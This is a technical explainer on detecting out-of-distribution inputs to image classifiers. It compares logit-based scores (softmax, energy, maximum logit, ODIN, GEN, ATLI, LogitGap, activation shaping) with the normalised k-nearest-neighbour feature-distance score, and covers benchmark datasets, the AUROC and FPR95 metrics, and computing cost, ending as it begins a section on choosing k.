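# Nearest-neighbour and logit-based detection of out-of-distribution inputs: how they work, where each wins, and what they cost

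## Detecting inputs from outside the training classes

An image classifier assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list, even when the picture belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising such pictures while the classifier is in use. Pictures that belong to one of the classes and come from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) point out in *In or Out?* that when a system detects an OOD picture, it can call in a person, move to a safe state or make no prediction.

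CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck, but none for digits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a picture of a house-number digit, and the classifier assigned a probability of 0.99 to one of its ten classes. An ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph got 1.0, so the 0.99 alone would have given no reason to suspect the digit. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and recorded an average top probability of 91%. They also found that familiar inputs tend to get even higher probabilities. Comparing top probabilities between inputs can therefore help detect unfamiliar ones, even where those probabilities are misleading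 as measures of certainty.

Open-set recognition, novelty detection and anomaly detection study nearly the same problem as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, find that researchers often use the names interchangeably and that the fields differ largely in how they test methods. In open-set recognition, researchers usually train on some of a dataset's classes and hold back the rest as unknowns. In OOD detection, they usually train on all the classes and take the unknowns from another dataset. Novelty detection has a single "normal" class, and anomaly detection allows for some abnormal examples in the training data.

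### From image to label

Take a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, that has learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes. An image passes through it in three steps.

1. The backbone, which is everything except the last layer, turns the image into a vector z of 512 numbers. These are the penultimate features.
2. A linear layer multiplies z by a matrix W with ten rows and 512 columns and adds a vector b of ten numbers. The result, Wz + b, is a list of ten raw outputs, one per class, called logits.
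3. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum, so that the ten results are positive and add up to 1:

probability of class c = exp(logit of c) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the top logit to 5 raises its probability to 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the overconfidence to this steep exponential, because a modest change in the logits can change the probabilities a lot. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the differences between them, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0.

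Logit-based scores use the logits from step 2 or the probabilities computed from them. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score uses the feature vector z from step 1. It divides z by its length, so that only the direction remains, and measures how far that direction is from the stored features of the training images. Because the linear layer compresses 512 numbers into ten, many different feature vectors produce the same logits, and the two types of score can disagree about the same image.

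Neither feature distance nor prediction confidence directly measures whether an input belongs to the training classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises this objection to both families of detectors. Features far from the training features mean that the input is unusual for the network, and an unconfident prediction means that the classes are hard to tell apart. A blurred or ambiguous photograph of a real cat can produce either result, and an animal outside the training classes that looks much like a cat may produce neither. The paper argues that such errors are irreducible for any detector that relies only on the features or logits of a classifier trained without OOD data. This argument does not establish how often the errors occur, which has to be measured.

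### Scores and thresholds

A detector computes one number for each input, the OOD score, and compares it with a threshold. Whether a high score means OOD or in-distribution (ID) is a matter of convention. A distance grows as inputs become less familiar, whereas the top softmax probability usually shrinks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) negates its distance so that high values mean ID. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a widely used benchmark, uses high values to mean OOD. Negating both the score and the threshold and reversing the inequality leaves every decision unchanged.

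The usual way to set the threshold is to score ID images held out from training and pick the value that accepts 95% of them. This requires no OOD examples. We know in advance that the detector will wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 ID images, but we don't know how many OOD images it will catch until some arrive.

Many detectors have further settings that need some tuning, such as the k in kNN. Several earlier studies tuned them on the same images they later used for testing, which inflates the reported performance. Zhang and colleagues instead set aside separate ID and OOD validation images, with no classes shared between the OOD validation and OOD test sets.

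### AUROC and FPR95

Most papers report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random ID input and a random OOD input in the right order. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

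Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and five OOD images, with high scores meaning ID. Seventeen of the ID images score above 0.95, and the other three score 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The OOD images score 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20.

The AUROC is the share of ID–OOD image pairs in which the ID image scores higher. Pairing every ID image with every OOD image gives 100 pairs. The seventeen high-scoring ID images score higher in all 85 of their pairs. The ID image at 0.80 scores higher than four OOD images, the one at 0.60 higher than three, and the one at 0.30 higher than one. The total is 93 of 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 93%.

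FPR95 uses the threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, which here is 0.60. Two of the five OOD images, with scores of 0.90 and 0.70, also pass, so the FPR95 is 40%. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still miss two in five unknown inputs, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would choose.

FPR95 has two meanings, because papers differ on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, uses ID, which gives the definition above. Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, measure it the same way. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and Zhang and colleagues use OOD as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise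 a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example above, catching at least 95% of five OOD images means catching all five, so the detector has to reject every image with a score up to 0.90. It then also rejects three of the 20 ID images, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 15% instead of 40%.

AUROC does not depend on which class is treated as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged, since correctly ordered pairs stay correctly ordered. A third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), does depend on which class is positive, and also on how many inputs of each kind the test contains. Some authors report a true negative rate instead of FPR95, which equals 100% minus FPR95 when ID is the positive class.

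### New classes and changed appearance

Test data can differ from training data through semantic shift or covariate shift, which *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines in the standard way. Under semantic shift, the test data includes classes that were missing from the training set. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but keep the same correct labels, as when a dog is out of focus or drawn rather than photographed.

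Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a blurred dog. Zhang and colleagues say it should not, because "dog" is still one of the classes and a person sorting dogs from cars would not call the picture unknown. Their "full-spectrum" tests therefore add such images to the ID side, drawing on ImageNet-C (15 kinds of corruption at five strengths), ImageNet-R (changes of style) and ImageNet-V2 (a fresh sample of the same classes). *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead places ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R among the OOD sets, so flagging the blurred dog counts as a success. That choice can make sense too, since an operator may well want a warning if a classifier becomes unreliable on blurred images. But a detector tuned for one purpose will score poorly on a test built for the other. Most benchmarks define OOD inputs as those from new classes,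 and under that definition a detector should not flag the blurred dog.

The two shifts often occur together. An image of a house number differs from a CIFAR-10 photograph in subject, colours, edges and textures, so a detector can detect it without using any information about classes. Zhang and colleagues left out some formerly popular OOD datasets because visible processing artefacts made them trivial to detect. They also included at least one dataset from the same source as the ID data in each near-OOD group.

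Near-OOD data closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD data plainly differ from them. There is no fixed boundary between the two, and Anthony and colleagues observe that studies use the terms in significantly different ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* itself uses two criteria. For CIFAR, it groups data by content, with other objects as near-OOD and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that a division by meaning is ambiguous, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD sets by how hard they had been to detect. Near-OOD data are therefore harder to detect than far-OOD data on ImageNet partly by definition, and this difference is little evidence of how closely they resemble the training classes.

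### The usual datasets

The table lists the four standard pairings from *OpenOOD v1.5*, which are still in use. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026), for example, uses the same near and far assignments.

| ID dataset | Classes | Training images | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
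| ImageNet-200 | 200 | about 240,000 (estimate) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 1.2 million | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet-1K, and the estimate is a fifth of the larger set. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, and Places365 contains scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K. iNaturalist contains images of plants, and OpenImage-O contains varied images that human labellers judged to be outside the ImageNet classes.

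When ImageNet-1K is the ID set, it is hard to find images that contain none of its 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if no object from an ID class appears in it, even in the background. They checked 400 random images from each popular OOD set for ImageNet-1K. Of the images they could judge, 41.6% in SSB-hard were ID, as were 25.6% in Textures, 4.9% in OpenImage-O and 2.5% in iNaturalist. Some of this overlap comes from the labels, since SSB-hard has a class "rainbow lorikeet" and ImageNet-1K has "lorikeet". Other images contain an ID object by accident, such as a zebra in a picture that Textures labels "striped". A perfect detector would accept all these images, and each would be counted as an error. On a set with the composition of the SSB-hard sample, its FPR95 would be close to 40%. To address this, the same researchers built NINCO, which has 5,879 images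 in 64 classes, and inspected every image themselves.

The ID data has errors too. An earlier project relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and left 2,597 of them without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked trained annotators to review these, and the annotators agreed that 655 show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". These 655 images now form an OOD test set. They passed human checks when ImageNet was made, so they are almost certain to be close to the ID classes. They also come from the same source as the ID images, which removes differences that might help a detector. They make up only about 1.3% of the validation images, so they distort ordinary results far less than the contamination of SSB-hard does.

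### From softmax to nearest neighbours

Statisticians were defining outliers in 1969 as samples that "appear to deviate markedly" from the rest, but current work on neural classifiers starts with the softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, a 2017 conference paper, which used only the top probability. In 2018 Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the features instead. They fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class and took the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one, which gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary widely. Liu and colleagues returned to the logits in 2020 with the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number and keeps their overall level, which the softmax discards. In 2022 Sun and colleagues found in statistical tests that the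 classes' features did not follow a Gaussian distribution, and replaced the fitted distributions with the distance to the k-th nearest training feature. They presented this as the first study to show that plain nearest-neighbour distance works for the task, although a 2020 method called CSI, which Salehi and colleagues list under novelty detection, had already used similarity to the nearest training sample as part of its score. The range of detectors has since grown. Of the 21 that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared in 2026, five use the classifier's output alone, ten work on features, four alter activations or weights before computing a score, and two combine features and logits.

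## How scores are computed from logits

A logit-based score reduces a classifier's raw outputs, the logits, to one number. For a classifier with K classes, the logits are f₁ to f_K, and the largest is f_max. All the scores below are signed so that a high value means in-distribution (ID).

### Maximum softmax probability

The oldest of these scores is the probability of the predicted class:

maximum softmax probability = exp(f_max) / sum of exp(fᵢ) over all classes

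Training raises the probability of the correct class on the training images, so familiar inputs usually have one dominant class. When Hendrycks and Gimpel showed photographs of scenes to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average top probability was 72%. Most CIFAR-10 images scored higher, and the top probability separated them from the scenes with an AUROC of 95%. It also separated correctly classified CIFAR-10 images from misclassified ones, with an AUROC of 93%.

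Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(f_max) gives an equivalent form:

maximum softmax probability = 1 / sum of exp(fᵢ − f_max)

Only the differences between logits remain, so a constant added to every logit has no effect.

### Maximum logit and energy

Two alternatives keep the overall level of the logits:

maximum logit = f_max

energy score = log of the sum of exp(fᵢ) over all classes

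The energy score takes its name from energy-based models, which assign low energy to likely inputs. Liu and colleagues define the energy as the negative of the log-sum-exp above, so a familiar input has low energy and a high energy score. The score is a smoothed maximum of the logits and lies between f_max and f_max + log K, where log K is about 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000.

The table gives all three scores for some invented logits.

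| Input | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 8, 2 | 0.881 | 10 | 10.13 |
| B | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987 | 5 | 5.01 |
| C | 10, 5, 5 | 0.987 | 10 | 10.01 |

Softmax probability ranks B as more familiar than A because none of B's other logits is close to its highest. Maximum logit and energy rank A far above B. C is B with 5 added to every logit, which leaves the softmax probability unchanged and raises the other two scores by exactly 5. A and C have the same maximum logit, but A's high second logit raises its energy score slightly and lowers its softmax probability.

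A short formula connects the three scores:

log of the maximum softmax probability = maximum logit − energy score

Liu and colleagues argue that this subtraction discards useful information, because both terms tend to be higher for ID inputs and partly cancel. The house-number digit that their CIFAR-10 classifier labelled with probability 0.99 had an energy score of 7.11, compared with 11.19 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph. Across six OOD datasets, replacing softmax with energy reduced average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on Textures and SVHN.

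Liu and colleagues explain why ID inputs get high energy scores by starting from cross-entropy training. For one training image, the loss equals the energy score minus the logit of the correct class. Reducing this loss raises the correct logit and lowers each of the others in proportion to its current probability. Once the correct class has most of the probability, raising its logit also raises the energy score. But adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy score without changing the loss, so training does not directly fix the score's overall level. Liu and colleagues also connect energy to the probability density of the inputs, since an energy-based model defines that density as proportional to exp(−energy). Ordinary classifier training never fits this density to the images, so the connection is a reason to try the score but does not guarantee that it works.

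### Why many similar classes are a problem for softmax

ImageNet-1K includes many dog breeds, so a clear photograph of a dog may produce high logits for several of them, and softmax divides the probability between them. Suppose five breeds have a logit of 10 and the other 995 classes have a logit of 0. The top softmax probability is only 0.20. If an unfamiliar object produces one logit of 8 and 999 logits of 0, its top probability is 0.75, which makes it look much more familiar than the dog. The maximum logit (10 for the dog and 8 for the object) and the energy score (11.6 and 8.3) both rank the pair correctly.

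Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum logit for this reason in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. With an ImageNet classifier, using the maximum logit instead of softmax raised AUROC from 80% to 87% on Textures and from 79% to 83% on scenes from Places365, but lowered it from 89% to 79% on one type of random noise. With a classifier of 365 scene types, average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of other types of scene, it rose only from 61% to 64%.

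On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little, the maximum logit scored 90.22% and softmax 90.08%. This fits the explanation, although the small and large experiments differed in more than class similarity.

The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can assign several labels to one picture, where a high probability for one class should not lower the probabilities of the others. Hendrycks and colleagues report that applying a softmax to such a classifier reduced AUROC by 19.6% on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects each.

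### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Temperature scaling keeps the softmax but divides every logit by a number T first:

score at temperature T = exp(f_max / T) / sum of exp(fᵢ / T)

At T = 1, the classes closest to the top one largely determine the score. A class 2 below the maximum matters a great deal, but whether another is 8 or 20 below makes almost no difference. At a high temperature, all the gaps count about equally. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* uses a series expansion to show that, for large T, the ranking of inputs depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the rest. Inputs A and B in the table both have an average gap of 5. Their softmax probabilities differ greatly at T = 1, but both score 0.3344 at T = 1,000. Adding a constant to all logits has no effect at any temperature.

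In that paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, raising the temperature improved detection, but the gains had mostly levelled off by T = 100. ODIN therefore adds a second component, a small change to the image itself:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the top probability at temperature T.
2. Compute the gradient of the log of that probability with respect to every pixel, which shows whether making a pixel brighter or darker would raise it.
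3. Shift every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the probability.
4. Run the altered image through the network and use its top probability at temperature T as the score.

The shift raises the log-probability by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. ID images tend to have larger gradients than OOD images with the same starting score, so their scores rise more and the two groups' scores move apart. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0012, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on crops from Tiny ImageNet.

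The improvement was much smaller on a harder test, in which a network was trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and the other 20 served as OOD data. FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. The main results also used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose T and ε, but an operator will rarely have a sample of the unknown inputs in advance. According to the paper's appendix, however, the choice of OOD images for tuning made little difference.

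### Generalised entropy

Entropy measures how widely a prediction is spread over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, use a version that is very sensitive to small departures from a fully confident prediction:

GEN score = − sum of p^γ × (1 − p)^γ over the M largest probabilities

The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1, and the ImageNet experiments use γ = 0.1 and M = 100. At γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of only 0.001 contributes 0.50 to the sum, which is 58% of the maximum for any class. In Shannon entropy, the same class would contribute about 2% of the maximum. The reasoning is that training pushes predictions on familiar images towards a single class, so even a little probability on other classes is a sign that the input may be out-of-distribution.

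GEN also leaves out the smallest probabilities because of this sensitivity. If 900 classes each have a probability of one in a million, each contributes about 0.25 to the sum. Together they add about 226, far more than the few plausible classes can, so random variation in these tiny values would determine the score.

GEN needs only the output probabilities, so it works with a commercial classifier whose logits and features are hidden. Maximum logit and energy cannot be computed from the probabilities, which do not determine the overall level of the logits. The supplement to *GEN* compares the scores on six ImageNet classifiers and four OOD datasets. GEN's average AUROC was 85.7%, against 81.9% for maximum logit, 81.6% for softmax and 80.1% for energy. Energy was slightly better than GEN on one network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with 94.9% against 94.3%. GEN discards the overall level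 just as softmax does, so this cannot be the only reason for softmax's weakness, and how a score treats the less likely classes also matters.

The supplement also tests how sensitive each score is to temperature (T), because developers sometimes build a temperature into a network to make its probabilities match its accuracy. On one transformer, the AUROC of softmax ranged from 78.0% at T = 0.2 to 88.5% at T = 2. Temperature cannot change the maximum logit's AUROC, because dividing every logit by the same number does not change the order of the inputs.

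### Using the shape of the sorted logits

Softmax, maximum logit and energy scores all increase with the top logit, but Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* that energy adds a term for the other logits, softmax subtracts one, and maximum logit leaves them out. They found that the best choice depends on the network. On ResNet-50d, a convolutional network, softmax had the best (lowest) FPR95 at 77.8%, and energy the worst at 86.1%. On MobileNetV3, a smaller convolutional network, energy was best at 64.3% and softmax worst at 75.0%. On the Swin transformer, maximum logit was best.

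Their method, ATLI, therefore learns from the network itself which logits to add and which to subtract. It sorts each image's logits from largest to smallest and treats each rank, such as the 190th-largest logit, as a separate signal. Setting it up takes four steps:

1. Create artificial OOD examples. Half are equal blends of two training images from different classes, and half are unlikely feature vectors drawn from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the training features.
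2. Measure how well each rank separates these examples from real training images, and keep the best 10% of ranks.
3. Give each of these ranks a plus sign if its logit is higher on average for the training images, and a minus sign otherwise.
4. Record the mean and standard deviation of the logit at each of these ranks and at the top rank, to put them all on a common scale.

The score of a new image is its rescaled top logit plus the average of the other selected logits with their signs. Setting up the method with 1,000 training images instead of 100,000 worked almost as well, with an average FPR95 of 48.1% compared with 47.8%.

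Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a simpler score called LogitGap. They observed that ID images tend to have a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than OOD images, and they measure the distance between the two:

LogitGap = f_max − average of the second- to N-th-largest logits

When N covers all the classes, this is the average gap that determines the ranking under high-temperature softmax. LogitGap restricts the average to the top N classes, which removes the many irrelevant classes at the bottom. In the earlier example, inputs A and B both have a gap of 5 over all three classes, but with N = 2, A's gap is 2 and B's is 5. By default, N is 20% of the number of classes. In an adaptive version, N is chosen using at most 100 ID images and artificial OOD examples made from their features.

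Liang and colleagues also prove that LogitGap has a false positive rate no higher than that of softmax when the temperature is above 2(K − 1). For 1,000 classes, this threshold is 1,998, and above it softmax already ranks inputs almost exactly by their average gap. The proof does not cover the usual temperature of 1, so the evidence for LogitGap is mainly experimental.

The table compares GEN, ATLI and the adaptive version of LogitGap with maximum logit and energy on ImageNet-1K. Each row uses different networks and OOD datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

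| Method and source | Networks | FPR95 of the method | FPR95 of maximum logit | FPR95 of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN (*GEN*) | six classifiers | 54.5% | 57.9% | 61.1% |
| ATLI (Shijo and colleagues) | six classifiers | 47.8% | 54.5% | 56.4% |
| LogitGap (Liang and colleagues) | one CLIP model | 74.9% | 77.5% | 81.6% |

ATLI's average AUROC was 86.9%, about five points above maximum logit and six above energy. On MobileNetV3, however, energy had a slightly lower FPR95 than ATLI. Shijo and colleagues also tested GEN on the same networks and data. Its average FPR95 was 50.5%, so GEN achieved much of ATLI's improvement over maximum logit without using any training images.

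LogitGap's ImageNet result comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text and not as an ImageNet classifier. Its logits here are similarities between an image and the names of the 1,000 classes. For a conventional classifier, Liang and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 test in which LogitGap's average FPR95 was 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for plain softmax and about 48% for both maximum logit and energy. The average AUROCs of all four scores were within one point of each other, with LogitGap highest at 90.6%.

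### Changing the features before computing the logits

Activation shaping alters the penultimate features and recomputes the logits from them. The detector then applies an ordinary score, usually energy, to the new logits.

*ReAct* (2021) clips feature values at a limit c, replacing anything higher with c. The limit might be, for example, the 90th percentile of feature values on ID images. Clipping is meant to reduce the unusually large values that some OOD inputs produce while leaving most ID features unchanged. Suppose a network has three features, and the logit of some class is the first feature plus the second plus twice the third. An OOD image with features 0.5, 0.8 and 6.0 gets a logit of 13.3, and an ID image with features 1.5, 1.8 and 1.9 gets 7.1. With c = 2, the OOD image's third feature drops to 2.0 and its logit to 5.3, which is below the ID image's unchanged 7.1.

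*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduces ASH, a method that sets a large share of an image's activations at a late layer to zero, for example the smallest 90%, and simplifies or slightly adjusts the rest. ASH needs no statistics from the training data because it uses only the current image's activations.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, examined why ASH works. They found that removing activations harms detection and that the benefit comes from enlarging the values that remain. Their method, SCALE, therefore keeps all the activations and multiplies them by one factor, which depends on the image's largest activations. Apart from the small constant that the last layer adds to each logit, this multiplies all the logits by the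 same factor. Their order stays the same, so the classifier keeps its accuracy.

ReAct and ASH can change which class has the highest logit. Djurisic and colleagues report no noticeable loss of accuracy from ASH, and an operator can keep the original predictions by taking the label from the original logits and using the altered ones only for the OOD score.

*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) uses information from just before the penultimate features are computed. At that point, a convolutional network has a small grid of values for each feature, showing how strongly the feature appears in different parts of the image. The network then averages each grid into a single number. A grid with values 0, 0, 0 and 4 and a grid with four values of 1 both become 1, although only the first has a strong local response.

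Catalyst computes the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum of each grid. It clips these values at a limit, as ReAct does with features, and adds them up. It then multiplies an existing score, such as energy, by the sum. This leaves the features and logits unchanged, although Catalyst can be combined with shaping methods that change them.

With an ImageNet ResNet-50 and four OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was 57.5% for energy, 30.8% for ReAct and 21.9% for SCALE. Adding Catalyst reduced ReAct's average to 17.0%. This is 4.9 percentage points lower than SCALE; the 22.25% improvement given in the paper is a relative reduction. Hassan and colleagues found only marginal gains over SCALE in telling CIFAR-10 from the similar CIFAR-100.

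The Catalyst paper attributes the method's success to information that averaging destroys, but its results only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, ReAct combined with the grid maximum had an FPR95 of 13.2%, clearly better than the 19.9% with the grid mean. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, however, the mean did slightly better than the maximum, even though the penultimate features already contain the mean. Part of the benefit must therefore come from multiplying the score by the total activation, which any method could compute from the ordinary features.

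All four methods use feature values, but none compares an image with stored training images. Their benefit varies greatly between architectures, and Hassan and colleagues tested Catalyst only on convolutional networks.

### Computing cost

A classifier already computes its logits to predict a label. Maximum logit then takes the largest of K numbers, while softmax and energy each require K exponentials and a sum. For ImageNet with a ResNet-50, that is 1,000 exponentials after a forward pass of about four billion multiplications. GEN, LogitGap and ATLI also have to find the largest values or sort them, which still takes very little computation.

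ReAct has to run the last layer a second time if the operator also wants the original logits. In a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the second run takes about two million multiplications, or 0.05% of the forward pass. Hassan and colleagues report an overhead below 0.01% for Catalyst.

None of these methods needs a feature store. The operator keeps the detection threshold and at most a small set of other values, such as ReAct's clipping limit or the mean, standard deviation and sign for each of ATLI's 100 or so selected ranks. Some methods need training or validation images to choose these values, but they don't need the images afterwards.

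ODIN is the main exception on time because its pixel shift requires, for every image, a backward pass through the whole network to compute the gradient and then a second forward pass. Without the shift, temperature scaling takes no longer than ordinary softmax. Some shaping methods are also slower than clipping or scaling. RankFeat, which Liu, Lochman and Zach describe, treats the feature grids inside the network as a matrix, finds its strongest component for each image and subtracts it before the remaining layers run.

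## How the nearest-neighbour score is computed

Unlike the logit-based scores, the k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score compares each new image with the training images. If the image belongs to a training class, many training images should have similar penultimate-layer features, so even the k-th closest should be near. An image from an unknown class should have fewer close neighbours.

### The algorithm

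Sun and colleagues prepare their detector once, in four steps:

1. Run every training image through the trained network and record its penultimate features. A ResNet-18 gives 512 numbers per image.
2. Normalise each feature vector by dividing it by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Every vector then has length 1.
3. Save the normalised vectors. For CIFAR-10, this feature store holds 50,000 of them.
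4. Score some held-out ID images with the procedure below, and set the threshold at the distance that 95% of them stay within.

Each new image then goes through four more steps:

1. Compute the image's penultimate features and normalise them.
2. Measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from this vector to every vector in the store.
3. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest, r_k, as the score.
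4. Accept the image as ID if r_k is within the threshold, and otherwise flag it as OOD.

The score does not use class labels after the network is trained. The k nearest neighbours may belong to several classes, and none of them has to belong to the class the network predicts.

The threshold has to be set on held-out images because every stored image is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. With k = 1, a threshold set on the stored images would be zero, and the detector would reject almost every new image.

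Networks trained with supervised contrastive learning (SupCon) add a block called a projection head after the penultimate layer. When Sun and colleagues used its 128 outputs instead of the 2,048 penultimate features, detection was worse on all their OOD datasets. They suggest that the smaller output preserves less information.

### Distance and angle

For two vectors u and v with lengths a and b, the squared distance is:

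squared distance = a² + b² − 2ab × cosine of the angle between u and v

After normalisation, a and b are both 1, which leaves:

squared distance = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees, their squared distance is 0.2 and their distance is 0.447. The distance is 0 for identical directions and 2 for opposite ones. The penultimate features of a ResNet are never negative, so their cosine similarities are never negative and the distance cannot exceed √2, about 1.414.

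Suppose a store holds five features whose cosines with a new image's feature are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. The distances are 0.200, 0.316, 0.447, 0.775 and 1.095. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector accepts the image if k = 3, where the score is 0.447, but rejects it if k = 4, where the score is 0.775. In practice, each k has its own threshold, set using the ID images.

A higher cosine always means a smaller distance, so a detector can rank images by either. *OODD* (2025), a paper on a related detector, notes that both lead to the same decisions but the cosine takes less computation, since for normalised vectors it is a dot product. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses 1 minus the cosine to the k-th neighbour. In the example with k = 3, that gives 0.1 instead of 0.447, but the images keep the same order.

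### Why normalisation matters

Without normalisation, the distance depends on the lengths of the features as well as their directions. Sun and colleagues found, as earlier studies had, that ID features tend to be longer than OOD features. Two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in nearly the same direction.

Suppose an ID image has a feature of length 30, and its nearest stored feature has length 20 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it. The raw distance between them is √(900 + 400 − 1,080), or 14.8. An OOD image has a feature of length 6, and its nearest stored feature has length 12 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The raw distance is √(36 + 144 − 86.4), or 9.7, so the OOD image is wrongly ranked as closer to the stored features than the ID image. After normalisation, the distances are 0.447 for the ID image and 0.894 for the OOD image, which ranks the two images correctly.

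Sun and colleagues found that normalising the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with SupCon reduced FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points, to 38.5%. The raw distance must therefore have had an FPR95 of about 99.5%, which is worse than the 95% that random guessing gives.

Other networks may gain much less from normalisation. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested feature normalisation on 44 ImageNet networks with a different distance-based score, the Mahalanobis distance. FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5% on the one SupCon network, but the average over all 44 fell only from 42.5% to 34.9%. If kNN behaves similarly, the 61-point reduction is close to the largest that normalisation can produce.

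Müller and Hein also dispute that OOD features are generally shorter. They note that the evidence came mostly from simple networks after very long training, and they find that the pattern does not hold for every network. On some networks, feature lengths vary greatly between and within classes, which is a reason to normalise even where OOD features are not shorter on average.

### What normalisation discards

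Normalisation discards the length of the features, which the maximum logit and the energy score retain. The logit of a class is:

logit = feature length × weight length × cosine of the angle between them + a constant

A class's logit is the dot product of the image's feature vector and that class's row of the last layer's weight matrix, plus a constant. If two images have feature vectors that point in the same direction but one is twice as long, its logits are also twice as large, apart from the constant. The maximum logit and energy scores therefore make the image with the longer vector look much more familiar, while the kNN score is the same for both.

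Where ID features are longer, this discarded length could help detection. In Kim and Yoon's results for another detector, NCI, the benefit depended on the network. NCI subtracts the average training feature from an image's feature and measures how well the direction of the result matches the weights of the predicted class. Adding a filter based on feature length reduced NCI's average FPR95 from 61.3% to 45.5% on an ImageNet ResNet-50, but changed it by less than one point on two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, tuning on validation data gave length a weight of zero.

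### Choosing k

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000 and chose a different one for each dataset.

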